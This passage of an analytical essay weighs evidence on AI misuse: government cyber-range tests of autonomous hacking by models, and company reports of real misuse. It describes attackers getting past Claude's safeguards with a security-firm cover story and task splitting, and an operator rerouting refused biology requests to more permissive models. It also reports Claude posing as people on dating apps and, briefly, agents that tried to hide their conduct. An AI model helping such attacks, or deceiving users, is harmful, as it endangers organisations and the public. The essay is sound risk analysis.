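Kapoor and Narayanan accept that poorly defended organisations are at real risk. They want schools, hospitals and utilities to get AI-assisted *red-teaming*, in which friendly testers attack an organisation to find its weak spots. They also want outside experts to be rewarded for reporting flaws in more than tech companies' products. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient.

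All of this would help, but a school may find it harder to fix weaknesses than to find them. If AI finds 200 weaknesses and the school's only technician can fix two a day, the repairs will take him 100 working days, and an attacker may need only one weakness that he hasn't fixed yet. AI could also speed up some of the repairs, but the school would still have to pay for any new server it needs.

### The Last Ones

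Since 2023, AISI has been testing how much of an attack AI can carry out without a skilled person. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

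Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better.

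OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had finished it before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs a power station. Mythos Preview had failed it in April, but it got stuck among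 the ordinary office computers and never really got to try the industrial ones.

The attack in Cooling Tower is also closer to a catastrophe than the one in The Last Ones. People can die if the power stays off for weeks, which is far worse than the theft of a customer database. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This revision raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it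 was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching, and it is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access.

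The absence of anyone watching matters a good deal, because it lets an unreliable attacker keep trying. Imagine that each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and that the attacker repeats it until he either succeeds or the defender notices a failed attempt and shuts him out. If nobody is watching, he eventually gets in. If the defender notices half of the failed attempts, the attacker's overall chance is 46%, and if the defender notices nine in ten, it is 32%. (With s for the chance of success and d for the chance that the defender notices a failure, the overall chance is s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)).)

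An AI's unreliability protects a bank with security analysts on duty overnight, but not a village school where nobody would notice an attack for a month. A simulated network without active defenders may therefore be fairly realistic for the organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about most.

### A network with no planted route

Another limitation of The Last Ones was that its builders had put the weaknesses there on purpose. AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did.

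Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software automatically blocks suspicious programs. The model begins without a login and has to recover a hash, or scrambled copy, of the password for the main administrator account in the research section.

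In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Zero Energy (hardened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Failed | – |
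| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Failed | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Failed |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. The behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat what they have read, at least in hacking.

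AISI attached many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well inside the simulation. This may have made the attack easier, since the aim was to steal a password hash. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

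The largest flaw in the test was a router that someone had accidentally misconfigured. The models used it to disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, which let them reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence of how well the models can break into a company's network from outside.

But ordinary companies are bound to have some badly configured routers too, if specialists left one in a secure network after spending five months on it and having a government agency review the design. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break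 into any hardened organisation, and he saw no evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against dangerous requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards matter for what criminals can do with GPT-6.2 Astra itself, but they don't help much against an open-weight model of the same skill, which Haigh expects to appear during 2027.

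In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI had already named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its own framework for dangerous capabilities. A company's rating of its own product is not independent evidence, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid a rating that would make the model harder to sell.

Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra were more mixed. The security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. This may be chance, or it may mean that Irregular's difficulty grades are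 a poor guide to which challenges a model will fail. If so, a defender can't safely assume that AI will fail at everything a human expert finds hard.

### Half of the balance

The tests measure what an attacker could do with AI but not what a defender could do with the same AI, so they don't show which side gains more. To find out, AISI could let one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra inspect Zero Energy, have a small team fix what it finds, and then set a second copy to attack the repaired network. If the second copy usually failed, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would look strong, since any company with $168 to spare and a competent team could protect itself. If it usually got in by another route, the argument would look weak even for rich companies.

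The low price helps both attackers and defenders. For $168,000, a criminal could pay for about 1,000 attacks like those on Zero Energy, if a typical run cost the same elsewhere. That would be cheap for a criminal gang, and a single test would be cheap for each of the 1,000 companies. But each company would still have to pay for repairs, while the criminal would profit from successful attacks without that expense.

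AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so Zero Energy, unlike the biology trials, gives no direct estimate of uplift. For a novice, the uplift may be close to what the AI can do alone, since he would almost certainly fail at Zero Energy with only a search engine. For someone who breaks into such networks for a living, the AI might mostly save time.

More attacks need not mean more catastrophic ones. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as highly likely to increase the speed and scale of attacks, but unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want. Most thieves would still want money, even if they could steal a company's research files in 15 hours rather than three weeks. The worry is mainly about the few attackers who already want to do mass harm but lack the skill.

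### Marcus on whether to panic

Marcus had argued for calm in May 2026, before the Zero Energy test. METR had just published a graph showing Mythos with a 50% success rate on software tasks that take humans up to 16 hours, and many people on Twitter were alarmed. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the graph covers only software development. He also wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He was responding to METR's graph, not AISI's hacking tests, but people could easily take his points as reassurance about hacking too.

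The point about reliability is correct for most jobs, but it is less reassuring about hacking, partly because criminals can try again and partly because models already complete some hacking tasks well over half the time. AISI's doubling times refer to tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a higher bar than the 50% in METR's main graph. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Twelve attempts are too few to show 99% reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all of them about one time in 20. But they do show a success rate far above 50%, at least when no one is watching for attacks.

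Marcus is also right that skill at software is not general intelligence. He guessed that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the tasks on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of work that people do online. But a hacker doesn't need an AI that can do most of those tasks, and Marcus himself has argued since 2023 that AI does not need to be general to cause harm.

His remark about the trend helps us judge how surprising a model is. A model can be exactly on trend and still be dangerous, just as a river that rises as forecast can still flood a house. The danger depends on the model's level of ability and on the defences it meets.

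If AI hacking ability grows at a steady rate, people can prepare for it. A hospital, for example, can estimate when models will be able to break into its network, and can replace its oldest machines before then. This works only if somebody makes a good forecast and the hospital acts on it. AISI studies these trends professionally and still expected Zero Energy to last through 2026, so a hospital is unlikely to forecast better.

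The index Marcus cited is also too broad to show whether a model has leapt ahead in hacking, because it averages over many abilities. That seems to have happened here, since the model he described as near the trend had exceeded AISI's trend for hacking. His own explanation of recent progress gives reason to expect this. He thinks that much of it comes from combining language models with tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, and that these work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check whether many exploits work.

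Marcus's best argument is that AI progress may not continue at its current pace. He compares people who extend the METR graph indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in a few months and expects a trillion-pound adult. He thinks shortages of chips or energy could slow progress, as could the limits of verification outside coding and mathematics. He may well be right, which would be a reason to doubt forecasts of unstoppable hacking systems. But even if progress had stopped the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, attackers with unguarded access to those models would still have had a tool good enough to threaten many networks.

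### The revision of September 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan changed their assessment of hacking after several incidents in which AI companies lost control of their agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September 2026, they wrote that advances in agents could plausibly upset the offence-defence balance in cybersecurity. They were not certain, but they thought agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that there was enough evidence of this for "urgent action". AISI published the Zero Energy results two and a half months later, and these probably would not have reduced their concern.

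Kapoor and Narayanan had already said in their reply to Thompson that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and that the transition would not be smooth by default. Their September essay is more urgent. In it, they admit that they underplayed the importance of jaggedness and therefore underestimated how quickly AI could improve in domains such as cybersecurity.

Jaggedness matters because an attacker can choose the domain. An employer replacing an office worker needs AI that is adequate at nearly everything the worker does, while a criminal can build his crime around whatever AI does best. If AI improves slowly at 49 skills and very quickly at the fiftieth, the economy may hardly change, but the risk of misuse can rise sharply. So Kapoor and Narayanan could be roughly right about jobs and still be too slow to worry about hacking.

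The skeptics could have predicted AI's rapid progress at hacking from their own 2025 argument about where AI improves slowly. That argument implies that AI should improve quickly at hacking, because hacking is easy to simulate and mistakes have few consequences.

The revision also somewhat weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restriction, at least for hacking. If attackers may soon gain more from AI than defenders do, the argument that restriction would backfire is no longer decisive. Their other objections remain, above all that a restriction is hard to enforce for more than a few months. They respond by looking for ways to shift the balance back towards defenders. A temporary restriction could help do this if defenders got the model first and used the time well.

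They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to identify specific risks and defend against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they want similar investment in defences against biological risks and risks from military AI, which they left out of their 2025 analysis. Treating each risk separately also seems sensible because AI capabilities are uneven. A model that takes over networks reliably may still give a novice little help in a laboratory, so the hacking results are weak evidence about pathogens.

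Kapoor and Narayanan think that many of their distinctive claims have held up, particularly their *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that society gets warnings before disasters. In the recent incidents, the agents' bad behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding what they had done. The public also reacted fiercely even though the harm was relatively small.

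The evidence supports this better for loss of control than for misuse. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, but a criminal using one has reason to cover them and can do it himself. A company that tests its own agents can also check its records afterwards, but there may be no records of what a criminal does with an open-weight model on his own machines.

Steady progress can also look sudden to the victim. If an attack has 30 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack about 4% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99.5% of the time completes it 86% of the time. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. On another of Irregular's tests, which measures whether a model can carry an attack through from planning to completion, the same two models averaged 27%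 and 59%. That improvement was large but comprehensible, whereas a company that waited for AI to break into a hardened network once or twice before taking the danger seriously would have had no warning.

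## Recorded misuse in cyberattacks, biology and elections

Records of real misuse show what people have actually tried to do with AI, not just what tests show it could do for an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 that there were hardly any such records, and AI companies have since published many. But the company that runs a model is often the only one that sees its misuse, and it has a financial interest in what the public concludes.

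### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. It blamed a group it named GTG-1002, which it said worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* gives the number as four, which would be about 13% of the targets.

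The attackers wrote a program that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tested whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. But Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, a pattern that the model had missed.

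| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Getting in | Scanned the network, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved their use on sensitive systems |
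| Stealing data | Copied databases and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, partly because requests at times came at several operations per second, far too fast for a person. The attackers used mostly ordinary open-source security tools, so their own contribution was largely the software that connected Claude to those tools.

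Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, which is different from uplift, or how much Claude added to what the group could do. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, and nobody knows how many. The group clearly gained time. If its hackers do only 15% of the work, the same team can run six or seven campaigns instead of one (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7), though time spent checking for results Claude made up would lower that number. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. It may be right, but GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that because its members were professionals.

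### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

After Anthropic published its account, US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. LeCun responded that Anthropic was scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation. (Regulatory capture is when companies get the government to write rules that protect them from competitors.) Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, dates Sacks's remark to October, a month before Anthropic published its account, so he was not reacting to the espionage campaign.

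LeCun claimed that the study is unreliable and that Anthropic aims to get rid of open models. Both claims have some merit.

Anthropic named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an attacker's server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Readers therefore had to take the company's word for nearly everything. One critic quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had spent the whole piece on how intruders can use its AI. Anthropic said the case probably reflected how attackers use other companies' models, but admitted that it could see only how its own were used.

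Companies that sell closed models do stand to benefit when governments scrutinise open-weight ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave its critics more reason to suspect a commercial motive. It covers seven areas of misuse, including biology, fraud and surveillance. The seventh is "distillation", in which a rival covertly trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic accuses companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the best-known open-weight models. Distillation may well be a security problem, since Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, but it also takes customers from Anthropic.

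Still, GTG-1002 would be an odd story to invent for this purpose. The attackers used a closed model and got past its safeguards with a cover story, so the incident is poor evidence that closed models are safe. In its account, Anthropic asked for better safeguards, more sharing of information and more use of AI in defence, not for restrictions on open models. It also volunteered that Claude had made things up, a weakness that someone inventing an attack to frighten senators would probably have left out.

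Some of Anthropic's later claims are easier to check because it published indicators of compromise for several cases in its September 2026 report. One case concerns a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software began to detect it. The hackers also took over companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and sent guests to pages that tried to install the malware. Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel method in July, which supports that part of the claim but doesn't confirm how much of the work AI did.

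LeCun's record as a judge of Anthropic's claims is mixed at best. In April 2026 he dismissed the hacking model Mythos Preview as nonsense and self-delusion, according to Public Policy's *I dubbi del settore sulle reali capacità del nuovo modello di Anthropic*. That same month AISI, which does not sell AI, found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. Sacks was more careful, saying that Anthropic was known for using fear as a strategy but that the world had to take the threat from Mythos seriously. His approach seems better, because a company's motive is a reason to check its claims but doesn't show that they are false.

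### The flaw that Google found

Google has different interests from Anthropic. It sells closed models, but it also signed the July 2026 letter defending open-weight ones. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had obtained a *zero-day* exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and had probably used AI to find the flaw and write the attack. Google said it had not seen this before, and in this respect the case went further than GTG-1002.

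The flaw was in a popular program for managing computers over the web. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the step in which a user confirms a login, for example with a code sent to his phone. The criminals planned to use the flaw against many victims at once.

Anthropic could read the attackers' conversations with Claude, while Google had only the finished attack script and had to guess how the criminals made it. The script was full of explanatory notes, like a programming tutorial, and included a severity score that an AI appears to have invented. From this, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with "high confidence" that AI had helped both discover and exploit the flaw. The script's style is good evidence that AI wrote it, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code.

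The type of flaw is another clue. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own security rule. A fuzzer would probably miss this because the program runs normally, but a language model can read the code, work out what the developer intended and notice the contradiction. This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of AI with fuzzers, because decades of fuzzing will have left many flaws of this kind in place. Defenders can now look for them too.

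The outcome fits the skeptics' expectations quite well. The attack worked only if the criminals already had the victim's password. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which fixed it. Google believes this may have stopped the criminals from using the flaw, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too. The first zero-day of this kind may therefore have had no victims.

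Criminals had more success in other cases. Anthropic describes people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. He also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These tokens let a thief into an account without a password. Others stole millions of payment card records. The case closest to physical danger rests on hackers' own claim that they could control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

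These crimes are serious, but all of them were committed to get money or secrets. They suggest that the offence-defence balance is under strain, though they don't show that anyone has tried to use AI to cut off a country's electricity.

Company records of misuse don't show how common it is. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. A company can count only the criminals it catches, so those accounts could represent most of the criminals who used Claude or a small fraction of them. If the number doubled next year, that might mean twice as much crime or better detection.

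### Scientists working on pathogens and toxins

In the September 2026 report, Anthropic also described five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The users were all working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a virus carried by mosquitoes, spread better and evade immunity | Classifiers blocked the grant application. Claude later helped to edit the team's research papers. |
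| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped for weeks with planning, data analysis and writing, but only older, weaker models answered |
| Finding out how poxviruses disable the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing venom toxins and optimising new ones | Helped to build the catalogue and the program |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the designs and co-wrote progress reports that hid what the toxins were |

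Anthropic says it did not establish that any of these people intended harm. Research on how a virus adapts to mammals can help spot the next pandemic early, and several toxins have become medicines. The company could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told the newspaper that nobody announces in "a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody.

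Some of the clues are also weaker evidence of misuse than they appear. The scientists disguised their location, but anyone in a country that Anthropic blocks has to do that to use Claude. It is more suspicious that the chikungunya work was meant to take place at a military institute and that one researcher told Claude to keep his descriptions vague, but even these could reflect defensive research or ordinary secrecy. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

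The scientists seem to have had most of their ability before they used Claude. The bird flu group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic judged that Claude's help in that case was mainly clerical, and it says the five cases are not evidence that Claude has brought a biological threat close. In the formula for marginal risk, N × (q − p) × H, p is high for these scientists, so q − p may be small.

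Narayanan and Kapoor's main reassurance about biology, that attackers lack materials and practical skill, doesn't apply to a state laboratory, which has both. Screening DNA orders would probably do little to stop it either. The public is protected from such a laboratory mostly because its government doesn't want to start a pandemic, or fears what would happen if it did.

The biology cases also support the skeptics' low opinion of refusals. The chikungunya request came through a platform that resold AI model access to dozens of researchers. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. He then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

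The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* is therefore a little too optimistic about the report. In it, David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the Initiative, finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse. He sensibly advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. But he also writes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is obviously true of hacking, but Anthropic did not go that far about biological weapons.

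These claims are hard to check. Anthropic withheld the names of the laboratories and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic says things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions. The complaint is fair, but some parts of the report deserve more trust than others. Anthropic admits that the work in three of the five cases went largely unblocked and that its ban on the platform didn't last. These admissions are more credible because they make the company look bad. Its conclusion that companies should offer advanced biology only to verified users deserves more suspicion, because that is much easier to do with a closed model like Anthropic's. An outside auditor with access to the logs could confirm that the conversations took place, but probably not what the scientists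 wanted.

Intent is clearer in another of Anthropic's cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. So physical obstacles did stop the group, at least that day, but it was using AI to try to overcome them.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

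In May 2023, Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that AI would create persuasive lies on a scale humanity had never seen, and that outsiders would use them to affect elections. The 2024 elections were a test of this warning, because a large part of the world's population could vote that year.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (December 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case that the magazine WIRED had collected of people using AI to make political content for that year's elections. For each case, they asked what the AI was used for and what similar content would have cost without it.

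In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated newsreaders so that the government couldn't punish real ones. In the other 39, they thought people could have made similar content cheaply with actors or ordinary editing software. They concluded that a shortage of lies had never been what limited misinformation, since people believe it mostly when it agrees with what they already think, and AI doesn't change that.

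This argument about marginal risk is a good one for the deepfakes of 2024, but WIRED could include only cases that somebody had noticed. Journalists might never hear about a chatbot that argues with voters in private messages, unlike a fake video of a president, which is meant for a wide audience. The cost comparison also works better for a single video than for a million different conversations, because hiring people is cheap only when few are needed.

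More recent evidence is consistent with the review. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce propaganda but had achieved no breakthrough with Google's tools. Marcus therefore appears to have been wrong about how soon the disaster would come.

### An experiment on persuasion

Marcus also said the lies would be persuasive, and there is now much better evidence about how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted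 with an AI about something unrelated.

The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. To give them a good chance, the researchers let them help choose the topics, paid each for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
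| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information. This part of the evidence supports Marcus.

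In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act *against their own self-interest*. They complained that most studies measure either a change of opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or a small sacrifice. They cited a study in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, and pointed out that people often do this anyway.

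Hackenburg and colleagues refuted the claim that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be, which readers might easily take from Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They did not refute the narrower prediction as worded, because they measured opinions and gifts of up to £1. Still, if AI beats world champions at changing opinions, it would be a little surprising for it to have no advantage when the stakes were higher.

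A proper test would ask people to do something they will regret, which no ethics committee would allow, but fraudsters do this all the time. Anthropic describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which about three in four profiles were Claude pretending to be a person. In two weeks, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. The company still hired people for video calls, and nobody compared Claude with a skilled human swindler, so this case does not refute the prediction either. But users did pay to keep talking to people who did not exist, and no human staff could have kept up so many conversations so cheaply.

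### From a conversation to an election

A 13-point shift in an experiment does not mean an election would shift by as much. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is more time than most voters will give a political campaign.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

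Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk with its AI and, generously, that a one-point shift in opinion raises a voter's chance of supporting the candidate by one percentage point. If these voters all talk to the AI on the eve of the election, the candidate's share of the vote rises by about 0.26 points (0.02 × 12.9), and his lead over a single rival by about 0.5 points. If they talk to it months earlier, his lead rises by less than 0.1 points. Either gain could decide an extremely close election, but hardly any other. If the rival has an equally good AI and reaches as many voters, the two effects roughly cancel.

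The 2% is the most worrying figure because it could be much higher if a company quietly adjusted its own chatbot before an election. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the company would not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. It could reach 30% of voters, which by the same arithmetic would change the lead by nearly 8 points. This risk is closer to LeCun's fear about who owns the assistants than to Marcus's fear of outsiders spreading lies, and the 78 deepfakes provide almost no evidence about it.

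### Four years without a mass-casualty attack

Skeptics can also point out that, outside war, there is no publicly known attack in which AI helped someone kill a large number of people, say 1,000 or more. By October 2026, the public had had capable chatbots for nearly four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. People have used chatbots to prepare much smaller attacks. Police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, killing only himself, had asked ChatGPT about explosives.

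Four years is a short time to learn about rare events. If such an attack has probability p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4.

| Yearly probability of an attack | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 53% | 5% |

Even a yearly probability of about 53% would produce the same clean four-year record one time in twenty. Nobody who studies the subject seems to think the probability is that high, but the record can't rule out much below it. If someone thought in 2022 that the yearly probability was equally likely to be 1% or 10%, then after four quiet years he should still give the 10% figure a probability of about 41%.

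Assuming that p stays constant makes the clean record look like stronger evidence than it is, because the chatbots of 2023 were much worse than those of 2026. If models could not really help with such an attack until the past year, only one year of the record is relevant, and even with a yearly probability of 95%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of no attack in that year.

Skeptics could strengthen their case by pointing to the lack of reported failures. Suppose that one in ten serious attempts to kill thousands of people with the help of AI succeeds. A yearly probability of 53% would then imply about 30 attempts in four years. If each attempt had even a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be far below one in a million. Nobody has reported close to 15 failed attempts, so very high probabilities are much harder to believe than the table suggests.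 The same reasoning is only weak evidence against a yearly probability of 1%, which implies less than one attempt in four years. It also assumes that failed attempts become public, but one that fails in somebody's garage may have no witnesses.

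## Probability estimates with misuse counted separately

The record so far can rule out only a very high yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack with AI, so any estimate relies partly on judgement. Many researchers and executives have published estimates of AI risk, usually as a single number called *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%, Elon Musk's as about 20%, and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.99%. It doesn't divide these estimates between misuse and loss of control.

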